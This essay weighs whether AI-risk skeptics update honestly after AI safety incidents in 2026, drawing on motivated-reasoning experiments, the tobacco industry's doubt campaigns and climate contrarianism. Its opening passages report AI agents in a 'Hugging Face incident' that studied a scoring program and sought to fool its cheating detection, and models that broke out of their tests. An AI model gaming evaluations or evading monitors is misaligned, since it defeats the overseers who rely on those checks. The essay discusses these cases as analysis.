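In September, the commentator Richard Hanania published a more detailed defense of optimism, *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026). He granted that there were reasons for concern but thought people were underselling the case for optimism. He compared the Hugging Face tests to crash tests on cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, which would destroy a lot of dummies without showing that the cars people drive are dangerous. He also called alignment a process rather than an endpoint, which is easier to defend than the claim that developers have already solved it.

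Hanania's car comparison fits the evidence that OpenAI's usual safeguards greatly reduce the danger. But seatbelts and airbags are special precautions that governments made carmakers install. A skeptic who relies on the comparison has accepted that AI is unsafe without safeguards, and can argue only about which ones to require and who should pay for them.

Nicholas Decker, a writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point using airplanes. Engineers have no grand theory of crashes, but they find out what went wrong and correct it. Decker thinks AI will be the same, so "we should expect alignment to happen by default". The incidents of 2026 partly support him, since companies learned from them and the next models did better. Unlike metal fatigue, however, AI systems can respond to inspections, which weakens his comparison. The agents in the Hugging Face incident studied how the scoring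 program might detect their cheating and then looked for ways to fool it.

Others argued that the incident was weak evidence about alignment. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers it more of a systems problem because the company should have isolated its tests properly. Anthropic likewise believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but adds that Claude should still behave well when other protections fail. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

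In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander criticized the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort in how little damage the attack did. He compared this to a patient who learns he has cancer and is reassured because his first symptom is only a mild cough. The mild damage is some evidence that the agents didn't want to hurt people, since agents that did would probably have done more harm, but it is much weaker evidence about what stronger agents could do by accident while pursuing some other aim.

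The least careful dismissals came from ordinary social media users. Casey Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collected several in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Some people told him that the attack was a marketing stunt, others that software has no intentions, and one that the models had just copied hacker stories from their training text. None of these replies depends on alignment being solved, and a very dangerous system could still lack intentions or copy hacker stories. But the replies came from different people, so they don't show that anyone moved the goalposts.

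Supporters of the marketing theory also have to explain why OpenAI hurt its own business. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that companies might have to slow AI development. Alexander found Altman's surprise hard to understand, because people who worry about AI had predicted something like this for years.

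That August, David Sacks wrote instead that a regulator for AI would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. He also said that Amodei considers the most advanced AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it "too powerful to centralize". A year earlier he had called artificial general intelligence overhyped, so he seems to have raised his estimate of what AI can do while remaining opposed to regulation. His 2026 argument against a regulator follows directly from what he had called his greatest fear in 2025, an alliance of corporate and state power, so it is not a new reason for an old conclusion.

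## How experiments separate motivated reasoning from honest updating

Andrew Ng and David Sacks kept their main conclusions after the incidents of 2026. Either an honest person or a biased one could have done that, and we can't tell from their public statements which they are. Psychologists can learn more about the people they study, because they can take away someone's reasons for a belief, or show the same evidence to people who disagree, and see what happens to their beliefs.

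### When the reasons go and the judgment stays

The laboratory finding closest to the charge against the skeptics is moral dumbfounding, in which a person keeps a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, a college-age brother and sister have sex once while traveling. They use two forms of birth control, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Students who objected often mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, and the interviewer replied that the story ruled these out. Many eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The share of students who said the siblings' behavior was OK rose from 20 percent at first to only 32 percent by the end.

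In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that such students still had reasons, because they had never believed the story's assurances. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable these were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to the siblings (20).

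Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 objected to the siblings' behavior. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of the 19 changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

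In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason left to condemn the siblings but still did. Such a person would believe that the siblings did no harm, that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if it harms someone, and that the siblings did wrong anyway. Four students gave those answers. In interviews, one explained that he had only meant that society disapproves, two changed an answer to remove the contradiction, and one stood by all three. Royzman and colleagues report a rate of 1 in 53. That is too low, because only 14 of the 53 lacked a reason to object and so could have been dumbfounded. But even 1 in 14, or 7 percent, is far below the 68 percent that the original interviews seemed to show. According to *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, those interviews had until then been the only direct evidence for dumbfounding.

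Critics of AI skeptics could make the same mistake as the first interviewers by assuming that people who stop mentioning a reason have given it up. If someone asks Ng to suppose that powerful AI is near, he may talk only about alignment, although he still thinks such AI is decades away.

Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have believed in the harm only because they already disapproved, since people who think an act is wrong tend to assume that it must be harmful. A skeptic could likewise come to believe that alignment is easy because he already thinks the fuss about AI is silly. His reason would be sincere, but he would have found it after reaching his conclusion.

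People can also keep believing a conclusion without wanting it to be true. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross, who gave people invented cases linking success as a firefighter to either liking or disliking risk. The researchers then thoroughly discredited the cases, but people went on judging as though the link were real, even though few of them can have cared which answer was right. They may have thought of their own explanations, for instance that a bold firefighter rescues more people.

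### How a wish can shape reasoning

Kunda's influential 1990 paper, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. Each memory can be true, and she feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought others to mind.

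Kunda thought that wishes have a limited effect on what people believe. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. On this account, a skeptic who wanted to reject precautions would argue that the risk was distant for as long as that was plausible, then look for a better argument, but an honest skeptic might do the same. Critics of this research had raised a similar problem in the 1970s, pointing out that people may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem more likely, given what they already believe.

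An experiment on the death penalty shows how hard it is to answer those critics. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students with strong views on the death penalty, half in favor and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They saw the results first, then the methods and some criticisms.

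Supporters of the death penalty rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8, giving 1.5 to the study that favored deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

These figures appear in a reanalysis by Guess and Coppock (2020), which also includes the students' reactions before they saw any criticisms. At that stage both sides moved toward the result they had just read. Opponents moved 0.4 points in favor of the death penalty after reading a study's finding that it deterred murder. Once they had read the methods and criticisms of that study, they reported moving 0.9 points against the death penalty. This fits Kunda's account, since the students may have needed material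 for a justification before they could dismiss an unwelcome result.

Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 118 people online and got much the same results, but they don't think it shows that mixed evidence polarizes people. One weakness is that the students estimated how much their own views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in people's reports of their own changes, but Guess and Coppock say nobody has found it by comparing attitudes measured before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later study of the same question, calls genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome". A few individuals could polarize even if the average doesn't move.

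The experiment also had no comparison group, because every student read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved toward the evidence they had read. Critics therefore shouldn't assume that bad news about AI makes skeptics hold their views more strongly. It is much better established that people rate evidence more highly when they agree with it.

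### Why honest people can read the same evidence differently

Even that finding doesn't prove bias. Suppose half of all AI safety tests are sound, meaning they always give the right answer, and the other half are no better than a coin toss. One of these tests indicates that a new model deceives its users. An optimist who was 90 percent sure the model was honest should now think there is only a 17 percent chance the test is sound. A pessimist who was 90 percent sure the model was deceptive should put the chance at 64 percent.

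The optimist and the pessimist rate the test very differently, but neither has made a mistake, because it is reasonable to doubt a test that contradicts something you had good grounds to believe. Both should still lower their confidence that the model is honest, the optimist from 90 percent to 75 and the pessimist from 10 percent to about 4.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that this kind of problem undermines two common types of experiment. In one, researchers describe the same study methods to everyone, but tell some people that the study reached a conclusion their party would like and others that it reached the opposite one. In the other, everyone gets the same information, but researchers attribute it to a friendly source for some people and a hostile source for others. The researchers want to change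 only what people are motivated to believe. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits people's earlier beliefs, and changing the source also changes how much reason they have to trust the information.

Political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised the same problem in 2019 about research on climate beliefs. A person who distrusts climate scientists will learn less from their reports, even if she only wants the truth. Her distrust may be unwarranted, but unwarranted distrust is a different fault from believing what she wants to believe.

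*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) presents a mathematical model of people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. In this model, every such person has a counterpart who has no preferred conclusion but starts with different beliefs. The two will hold identical beliefs after seeing the same evidence, whatever it is. Following them over time, or on several questions at once, doesn't help to tell them apart.

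If Ng reasons as the model assumes, even a complete record of his opinions since 2015 could not show whether he is the biased person or the unbiased double. The double might need peculiar starting beliefs, which a critic could fairly call unreasonable, but that objection would not show whether Ng's reasoning was motivated.

### Experiments that isolate the motive

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler described a way around this problem. He asked people factual questions on politically charged subjects and had each person give a median guess, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true answer was either higher than their guess or lower, and had to judge how likely the source was to be telling the truth.

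Someone who updates honestly learns nothing from this message about whether the source is truthful. Suppose the source either always tells the truth or always lies, and the message is "higher". A truthful source sends that message if the answer is higher, and a lying source sends it if the answer is lower. The person thinks each answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should trust the source as much as she did before. The same is true if the message is "lower".

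People's existing beliefs therefore can't explain why they would trust one message more than the other. Thaler found that they trusted a message more if it moved them toward a belief their politics gave them reason to want. This pattern appeared on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. It is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than the death-penalty ratings are.

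The test depends on people reporting their medians correctly. Someone who privately thinks there is a 60 percent chance the answer is above her guess should find the message "higher" more believable, whatever she wants to be true. If people's guesses were off in a direction that matched their politics, honest answers could look biased. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a successful test has to change the motive itself, and that nobody had yet done this cleanly.

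Little and Nunnari (2025) tried to separate motivated reasoning from honest updating in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* by changing the order in which people learned things. The order makes no difference to someone who updates honestly. If one report doubles her odds that a claim is true and another halves them, she ends up where she started whichever she reads first. But wanting a conclusion to be true can distort only the evidence a person reads after she starts wanting it.

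In the first experiment, people considered real ballot proposals. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposal before reading arguments about it, and others learned this afterward. An endorsement from their own party influenced people more than twice as much as an argument in favor, but its effect was the same whether they learned of it before or after reading the arguments. They seem to have used the endorsement as information about the proposal, and it didn't distort how they read the arguments.

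In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who read the information before learning their side, those arguing in favor were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12 percent among people who learned their side first. Knowing their side apparently changed how they read the information.

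Thaler found political bias but Little and Nunnari did not, perhaps because their proposals had supporters and opponents in both parties. Most people probably cared less about these proposals than about immigration or guns. The experiments also measured different things, since Thaler asked whether people trusted a source and Little and Nunnari mostly asked how they would vote.

Little and Nunnari speculate that motivated reasoning may be most common among people who spend a lot of time arguing about politics, such as activists and politicians. If so, people who argue about AI in public are at greater risk of it than people who only read about AI. Ng and Nick Bostrom had taken opposite sides by 2015, before almost all the evidence about language models arrived. However, the people in the experiment were defending a position that a researcher had just given them, and someone who has studied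 a subject for decades may behave differently.

Experts might also be better than other people at justifying what they want to believe. *Bayesian or biased?*, another paper by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, gives some reason to doubt that cleverness makes bias worse. They compared people's political beliefs after seeing new evidence with the results of an unbiased calculation. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking were closer to those results. But the participants were not experts with a public position and a reputation to protect.

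### What a proven motive would change

These experiments show tendencies in groups, so they can't establish why a particular skeptic believes something. His public statements rarely can either, because they give his conclusion and some of his reasons, but usually not how confident he was beforehand, which sources he trusted or what he left out. Private documents that contradicted his public statements would be much stronger evidence.

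Even a suspicion of bias should make listeners give an expert's word less weight. Suppose an unbiased expert has an 80 percent chance of calling alignment easy if it is easy and a 20 percent chance if it is hard. Hearing her say so should multiply a listener's odds that alignment is easy by four. Hearing it from a biased expert who would say it in either case should not change the odds. If the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be either kind of expert, the chance of hearing "alignment is easy" is 90 percent if it is easy and 60 percent if it is hard, so the statement should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

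This discount applies to claims that listeners take on trust, not to arguments they can check. A reader can ask whether the three events in Ng's Senate estimate are independent without knowing anything about his motives. If they aren't, the calculation is wrong. Whether its source profits from selling AI doesn't affect whether it is correct.

Most real arguments contain some motivated reasoning and some honest updating. A skeptic might accurately describe ten tests in which AI systems behaved well and leave out two in which they didn't. Readers could verify everything he wrote and still get the wrong impression. A known motive is therefore a good reason to look for missing evidence, whether the writer is a skeptic or an advocate of precautions, but it does not show that any is missing.

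### The data that could test AI skeptics

To test AI skeptics properly, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a major safety test or incident. An existing forecasting panel could do this if it added questions about alignment and precautions.

Little and Nunnari point out that we can't tell whether a person updated correctly without knowing how she interprets the evidence. So besides measuring beliefs before and after a test, the researchers should ask beforehand how likely each result would be if alignment were easy and how likely if it were hard. Someone might say in June that the next leading model would be three times as likely to cheat if alignment were hard as if it were easy. If the model cheats in July and she says the result isn't evidence either way, she has changed her interpretation of the test after seeing the result. She may have a good explanation,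 such as a newly discovered fault in the test, but she would have to give it.

This record would not prove that anyone was unbiased, because a biased person could choose convenient probabilities at the start. It would still show when people move the goalposts after the event.

Detecting the motive itself would take an experiment like Thaler's. Researchers could ask skeptics and worried people for their median guesses of how often a new model cheats in a particular test, then tell each person that the true rate is higher or lower than their guess. If skeptics tended to trust the reassuring message more and worried people the alarming one, both groups would show the bias Thaler found in politics. Researchers could also adapt the second ballot experiment by having AI researchers read a mixed set of findings before or after learning which side they must argue. With enough participants, either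 experiment could estimate how common the bias is in each group, but neither could show whether Ng's or LeCun's reasoning was motivated.

Taking part in a study might also change how people reason. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people thought more carefully if they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they were told this before they saw the information. Skeptics who knew that researchers would publish their forecasts might therefore reason better than usual, and the study would underestimate how biased they normally are.

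## How the tobacco industry changed its defence

Private documents can settle questions about motive that experiments and public statements leave open. The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million documents from tobacco companies, many of which became public through leaks and lawsuits. Historians and a federal court used them to compare what the companies told smokers with what the companies were hearing from their own scientists and lawyers, but nobody has a comparable record for AI skeptics.

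### From "no proof" to "everyone knew"

By 1953 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the cigarette companies decided to respond together. They met at the Plaza Hotel in New York (CNN Money, 2006). The presidents of five companies planned the response and hired a public relations firm, according to the federal appeals ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). They agreed that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less likely to cause what the firm called "you-know-what". Such a claim would have implied that other cigarettes did cause it.

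On January 4, 1954, the tobacco companies ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also said they believed their products were not harmful to health, and promised to pay for research overseen by scientists with no stake in the industry.

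Some of this was defensible in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the government's fraud case against the companies, the trial judge found that the evidence grew from 1953 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964 (Kessler, 2006). A company that said "not proven" in 1954 and "proven" in 1965 would have changed its mind at a reasonable time, but the tobacco companies went on calling it an open question for more than forty years.

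Meanwhile, tobacco companies' own staff were recording their views of this strategy. In a July 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, assessed the damage the coming Surgeon General's report might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* presents the document as evidence that top executives already knew smoking was dangerous.

The most famous document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal to answer critics in cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The longer extract in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* is a little less damning. The author added that a controversy would give the company a chance to "put across the real facts", and may have believed that those facts favored cigarettes.

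A 1972 memo is harder to excuse. In it, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, told the institute's president that the industry had relied on one strategy for nearly twenty years. SourceWatch quotes him describing it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

When smokers with cancer sued, the companies also argued that the plaintiffs had known the danger all along. *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (Proctor, 2006) examines how the industry used historians in US trials between 1990 and 2002. Some testified that the public had always known cigarettes were harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame. Historians also testified that doctors had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies had acted responsibly in saying there was no proof.

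Proctor found that the companies argued "scientific controversy" and "everybody knew" at the same time, whereas The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* says they dropped the first argument and took up the second. A change of mind can't explain two arguments made at the same time. It might have explained a switch from one to the other, if the companies had learned something in between.

Proctor gave more detail in a *Lancet* essay, which History News Network reprinted as *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?* By early 2004 about 30 historians had testified for the companies and two, including Proctor, for the people suing them. A third, Allan Brandt, was preparing to testify against the companies in the federal case. Kenneth Ludmerer, who was president of the American Association for the History of Medicine, had worked on at least 13 trials for the defense and earned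 more than half a million dollars. He testified that even after 1964 there was "room for responsible disagreement" with the Surgeon General. He had never published on the history of tobacco. He said under oath that lawyers had drafted his report in the federal case to save him time, but that it reflected his views.

Proctor thinks these historians were useful to the companies because of what they left out, since the companies asked them only about subjects that would help the defense. He does not accuse them of lying. One of them, Peter English, had seen only the industry documents that people showed him in cases he worked on. Proctor has testified against the industry, so he may have been selective too, but readers can check the testimony he quotes.

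The common-knowledge argument has also worked outside the United States. South Korea's Supreme Court held that smokers widely knew the risks because newspapers had reported them since the 1960s. *Epidemiological evidence in law* objects that long-term smokers often start as children, who may not fully understand the danger.

### Why the two arguments sit badly together

The claims "no proof" and "everyone knew" do not strictly contradict each other. Villagers may know that a well makes people sick before anyone has tested the water. Courts also let defendants argue in the alternative, so a man can claim that he wasn't at the scene and that, if he was, he acted in self-defense.

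The tobacco companies could not fairly blame people for smoking after paying for decades of publicity meant to make smokers doubt the warnings. Their common-knowledge defense relied on smokers having believed those warnings.

### What the court accepted as proof of bad faith

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. To prove fraud, the government had to show that particular executives intended to deceive people. Critics who accuse an AI skeptic of moving the goalposts would have to show something close to that.

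People rarely record an intention to deceive, so the appeals court explained how a judge may infer one. It described a pattern with three parts:

1. A company's research supports a claim, such as that smoking is addictive.
2. People inside the company accept the claim in their memos.
3. A senior executive publicly denies it.

The judge may then infer that the executive meant to deceive, even without proof that he read a particular memo. The court thought it fair to assume that the people running a company knew what its research had found.

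Philip Morris fits the pattern closely. William Farone, a scientist who worked there for eighteen years, testified that he never met a scientific colleague who said smoking didn't cause disease. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they did not dispute it but asked how the company should respond. In a 1971 television interview, the company's president, Joseph Cullman, denied that cigarettes were a hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although his vice president for research had told him otherwise two years earlier.

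The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations warned its president that someone might find they were making false or misleading statements to sell cigarettes. In 2006, Judge Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the companies were still not admitting the effects of smoking in 2005, CNN Money reported. In a later opinion in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, she repeated her finding that they knew of the scientific consensus by January 1964 at the latest.

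In the companies' defence, R.J. Reynolds (2010) made the serious argument to the Supreme Court that nobody had found that any individual said something they believed to be false. It added that much of what the companies had told the public was opinion about ongoing scientific disputes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The D.C. Circuit had already cited Cullman's interview as direct evidence of a knowing falsehood, but it acknowledged that the trial judge had relied mostly on circumstantial evidence.

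Even thousands of the tobacco industry's internal documents rarely showed exactly what a person believed when he spoke. An observer who has only Andrew Ng's interviews, newsletters and Senate testimony has much weaker grounds for accusing him of bad faith.

Kessler ruled that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back designs for less hazardous cigarettes. She also found that Liggett had left the conspiracy, and ordered no remedies against it, because it had admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, restricted its own advertising and helped the government's case. Liggett said openly that its old position was wrong, as an honest updater should.

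### Low-tar cigarettes and the claim of a safer product

The tobacco industry also made an argument similar to the already-solved one. While still denying that smoking caused disease, the companies sold low-tar brands to worried smokers as less harmful. Smokers who believed the advertisements could accept that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous and still see no need to quit.

Low-tar cigarettes failed because smokers changed how they smoked. People addicted to nicotine puffed more often, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers to get roughly as much nicotine as they were used to. The extra smoke they inhaled could cancel out the advertised reduction in tar.

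The companies knew by the early 1970s that these brands were unlikely to make smokers healthier. For a time they understood the problem better than regulators and public health researchers did. Farone testified that people at Philip Morris, including his supervisors, tried to keep the company from publicly acknowledging the problem.

AI companies could repeat this part of the tobacco story more easily than any other. Like tobacco companies, they know more than outsiders about their newest products, and their safety tests can give reassuring results that don't hold in use. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 were an example, but Anthropic published the failure. An AI company would be doing the equivalent of running the low-tar advertisements if it knew its tests missed serious misbehavior and kept citing them as evidence of safety.

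### How AI skeptics differ

The AI skeptics' arguments are more consistent with each other than the tobacco companies' were. Someone can say that powerful AI is both distant and easy to align without blaming anyone for believing either claim, whereas the tobacco companies blamed smokers for believing what the companies had told them.

AI skeptics also have more room for honest disagreement than the tobacco companies had after 1964. By then the companies were denying a scientific consensus, whereas AI researchers still disagree widely about the risk of losing control. In that respect the skeptics' position resembles the companies' in 1954. But a lack of consensus doesn't excuse people who say things they don't believe. Kessler found that the companies began falsely denying the link in the 1950s, before scientists agreed on it, even though they had already acknowledged it in their own documents.

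Many AI skeptics, such as Melanie Mitchell and Ernest Davis, are academics with no product to defend, so they are less likely to share the tobacco companies' motive. Companies can still use their work. Tobacco companies often cited the statistician R. A. Fisher and Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic, who had doubted the evidence against cigarettes. Because a company can quote sincere doubters, an academic's words in an industry advertisement are weak evidence of the academic's motive. Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg are closer to the tobacco executives' position, because they help run companies that build AI.

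Similar tactics are poor evidence of similar motives. In Scientific American's *What Can Be Done about Pseudoskepticism?*, Michael Shermer lists methods that other industries copied from tobacco, including minimizing the problem, calling for more evidence and hiring friendly scientists. He quotes a veteran lobbyist as saying that anyone who can "do tobacco" can do almost anything in public relations. Yet Shermer is among the AI skeptics quoted in Yampolskiy's survey. He presumably doesn't think he is copying the tobacco companies, and he may well be right. People also minimize a danger because they sincerely think it is small, or ask for more evidence because they are unsure.

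A more revealing comparison between AI risk skeptics and the tobacco industry is who controls the evidence they call for. Ng asked Congress to have government agencies estimate the risk of AI catastrophes. The tobacco companies put their own executives on the boards of their joint research and publicity bodies, which paid for projects meant to produce favorable results and witnesses for lawsuits. Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) reproduces Kessler's finding that the industry's lawyers told scientists which research to do and vetted their papers. Critics would have much better grounds for the comparison if an AI company treated outside evaluators that way.

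### What the disclosures of 2026 add

When Seth Baum wrote about politicized skepticism in 2018, he had no internal records showing what AI skeptics privately believed. The public now knows much more about what happens inside AI companies, largely from the reports on the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

These disclosures fit the first two parts of the appeals court's pattern, since the companies' own investigations found dangerous behavior and their staff acknowledged it. The third part is missing because OpenAI and Anthropic published the findings. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, which may have been negligent but was not necessarily dishonest.

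A court applying the tobacco test would still ask, for instance, what Anthropic's staff had already learned about the break-ins when they published a "very low" risk rating, six days before disclosing the break-ins. The timing alone doesn't show that anyone hid anything, because companies need time to investigate.

The disclosures are even less informative about the skeptics, because Ng and LeCun don't run OpenAI or Anthropic and those companies' reports can't show what either man privately thinks. Internal documents from Meta or Nvidia would be more useful, because their chief executives have publicly resisted a coordinated slowdown or new safety laws. If Meta's researchers had told Zuckerberg that competition and liability would not keep its models safe, his public confidence in those incentives would seem less sincere.

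The companies also chose most of what they disclosed, whereas the tobacco industry lost that control. Merrell Williams took the Yeaman memo and other papers while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, and the papers eventually reached Congress and a researcher in California. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry (1995)* introduced a series of medical journal articles based on the company's leaked papers and other documents. US courts then forced the industry to reveal its secrets, and six million documents became public in 1998, according to Hirschhorn's *The Tobacco Industry Documents*.

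More than forty years passed between the Frank Statement and those articles, so the lack of a similar archive for AI is weak evidence that AI companies are honest. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is hiding incriminating papers, and that such papers would have a 10 percent chance of coming out within ten years. If nothing comes out in that time, the observer's estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

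### Companies that warn about their own products

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, explained the tobacco industry's playbook on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. The episode's introduction argues that AI's rapid spread makes it more important to tell genuine scientific uncertainty from manufactured doubt. This is a good reason to look for manufactured doubt about AI, but it doesn't show that anyone has found it.

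The obvious objection to the comparison is that several leading AI companies tell the public their technology could be catastrophic, whereas the companies behind the Frank Statement said they believed cigarettes were harmless. The tobacco companies also agreed not to compete on safety, while Anthropic advertises its concern about safety. An industry would struggle to maintain a joint denial when some of its largest members publicly contradict it.

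This objection applies only to companies that give warnings, and not to everything they say. A company could be honest about the dangers of future AI and still mislead customers about the faults of the model it is selling now. Smokers who bought low-tar cigarettes had often heard that smoking was dangerous, but tobacco companies deceived them about whether those cigarettes were safer.

If an AI disaster happened, a company that had publicly warned of the risk could also argue that "everyone knew" and that people had used its products anyway. Secondhand smoke shows the limit of that defense. The tobacco companies believed that public opinion about secondhand smoke might decide whether their industry survived, because smokers could in theory accept a risk for themselves but not for the people breathing the same air. Most of the people harmed by a loss of control over AI would likewise have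 had no say in whether companies built it.

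## How arguments against climate action changed

Critics of the fossil fuel industry say that opponents of climate action have retreated through four positions. At first they said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing the warming, then that it would do little harm, and finally that it wasn't worth the cost of fixing. Rutger Bregman had a retreat like this in mind when he compared AI skeptics to climate deniers. Researchers have tested this account by training computers to sort hundreds of thousands of articles, videos and speeches by the arguments in them. They found that arguments about costs and policies became more common, but most of the older arguments stayed in use.

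The case for cutting emissions, like the case for AI precautions, requires several claims to be true. The planet must be warming, people must be causing it, the results must be harmful, and a remedy must be worth its price. Opponents need to refute only one of these claims, so different people will naturally attack different ones. In 2004 the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf sorted skeptics into those who denied the warming trend, those who denied that people caused it and those who denied that it would do harm.

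Someone who moves along this chain of arguments may simply be learning. A person who doubted the warming, saw better temperature records and then asked whether the sun was responsible has accepted that the planet is warming and raised a reasonable question about the cause. But she should then stop denying the warming, because attributing it to natural causes assumes that it is happening. If opponents kept making both claims, they were probably not following the evidence from one argument to the next.

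### Think tanks and blogs from 1998 to 2020

For *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues collected 255,449 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs, most of them American. They sorted claims into five groups: warming isn't happening, people aren't causing it, it isn't bad, solutions won't work, and climate scientists and their allies are unreliable.

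The researchers first asked 60 undergraduates to label example paragraphs for training the model. The students agreed with one another too rarely, so 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, replaced them. At least three volunteers read each example without knowing who wrote it. The trained model then sorted about 4.6 million paragraphs and found claims of these five kinds in 515,005 of them.

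The think tanks did not go through the four positions in order. When the record begins, they were already splitting most of their attention about equally between attacking solutions and attacking scientists. After 2008, they consistently attacked solutions more. Claims that warming wasn't real, human-caused or harmful made up a smaller share, which held steady or fell. The blogs attacked climate science and scientists more than anything else throughout, though they also came to say more about policy.

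So the think tanks didn't invent the cost argument after their other arguments had failed. That counts in their favor on the first of the four tests for a change of argument, which is whether someone held the later reason early on. But the record starts in 1998, when the dispute was already at least a decade old, so they could have retreated to the cost argument before then.

When members of Congress introduced a climate bill, and again before a vote, think tanks wrote more about the harm climate policies would do. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House narrowly passed a bill to limit emissions, such claims made up over 40 percent of all the claims they made. This has an innocent explanation, since people naturally criticize a bill once it has been proposed. The steady growth of the claim that clean energy doesn't work is harder to excuse. Its share was highest in the spring of 2020,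 after the cost of renewable power had plummeted. Some objections to wind and solar power have nothing to do with price, such as the need for electricity on calm nights. Still, one would expect honest doubters to become quieter as the technology improved.

Coan and colleagues also had funding data for 14 of the think tanks. Those that got a larger share of their money from ten major conservative donors attacked scientists more and solutions less. This fits Seth Baum's suggestion that different motives favor different arguments, but the sample is very small, and donors may have chosen groups that already made the arguments they liked.

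In a test, the model missed about a third of the paragraphs that attacked solutions, but only about a tenth of those that said warming wasn't harmful. Its counts therefore probably understate how much the think tanks wrote about solutions, though this wouldn't produce a rising trend unless the errors changed over time. The model also counts claims whether or not they are false, including some that mainstream researchers make, such as that carbon capture is unproven at scale.

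### YouTube and the difference between shares and numbers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online misinformation, found a larger shift on YouTube. For *The New Climate Denial* (2024), it ran the same model on transcripts of 12,058 videos from 96 channels that had promoted climate denial. The videos dated from January 2018 to September 2023. Claims that warming wasn't happening or that people weren't causing it fell from 65 percent of the total to 30 percent. The center calls these claims "old denial" and the other three kinds "new denial".

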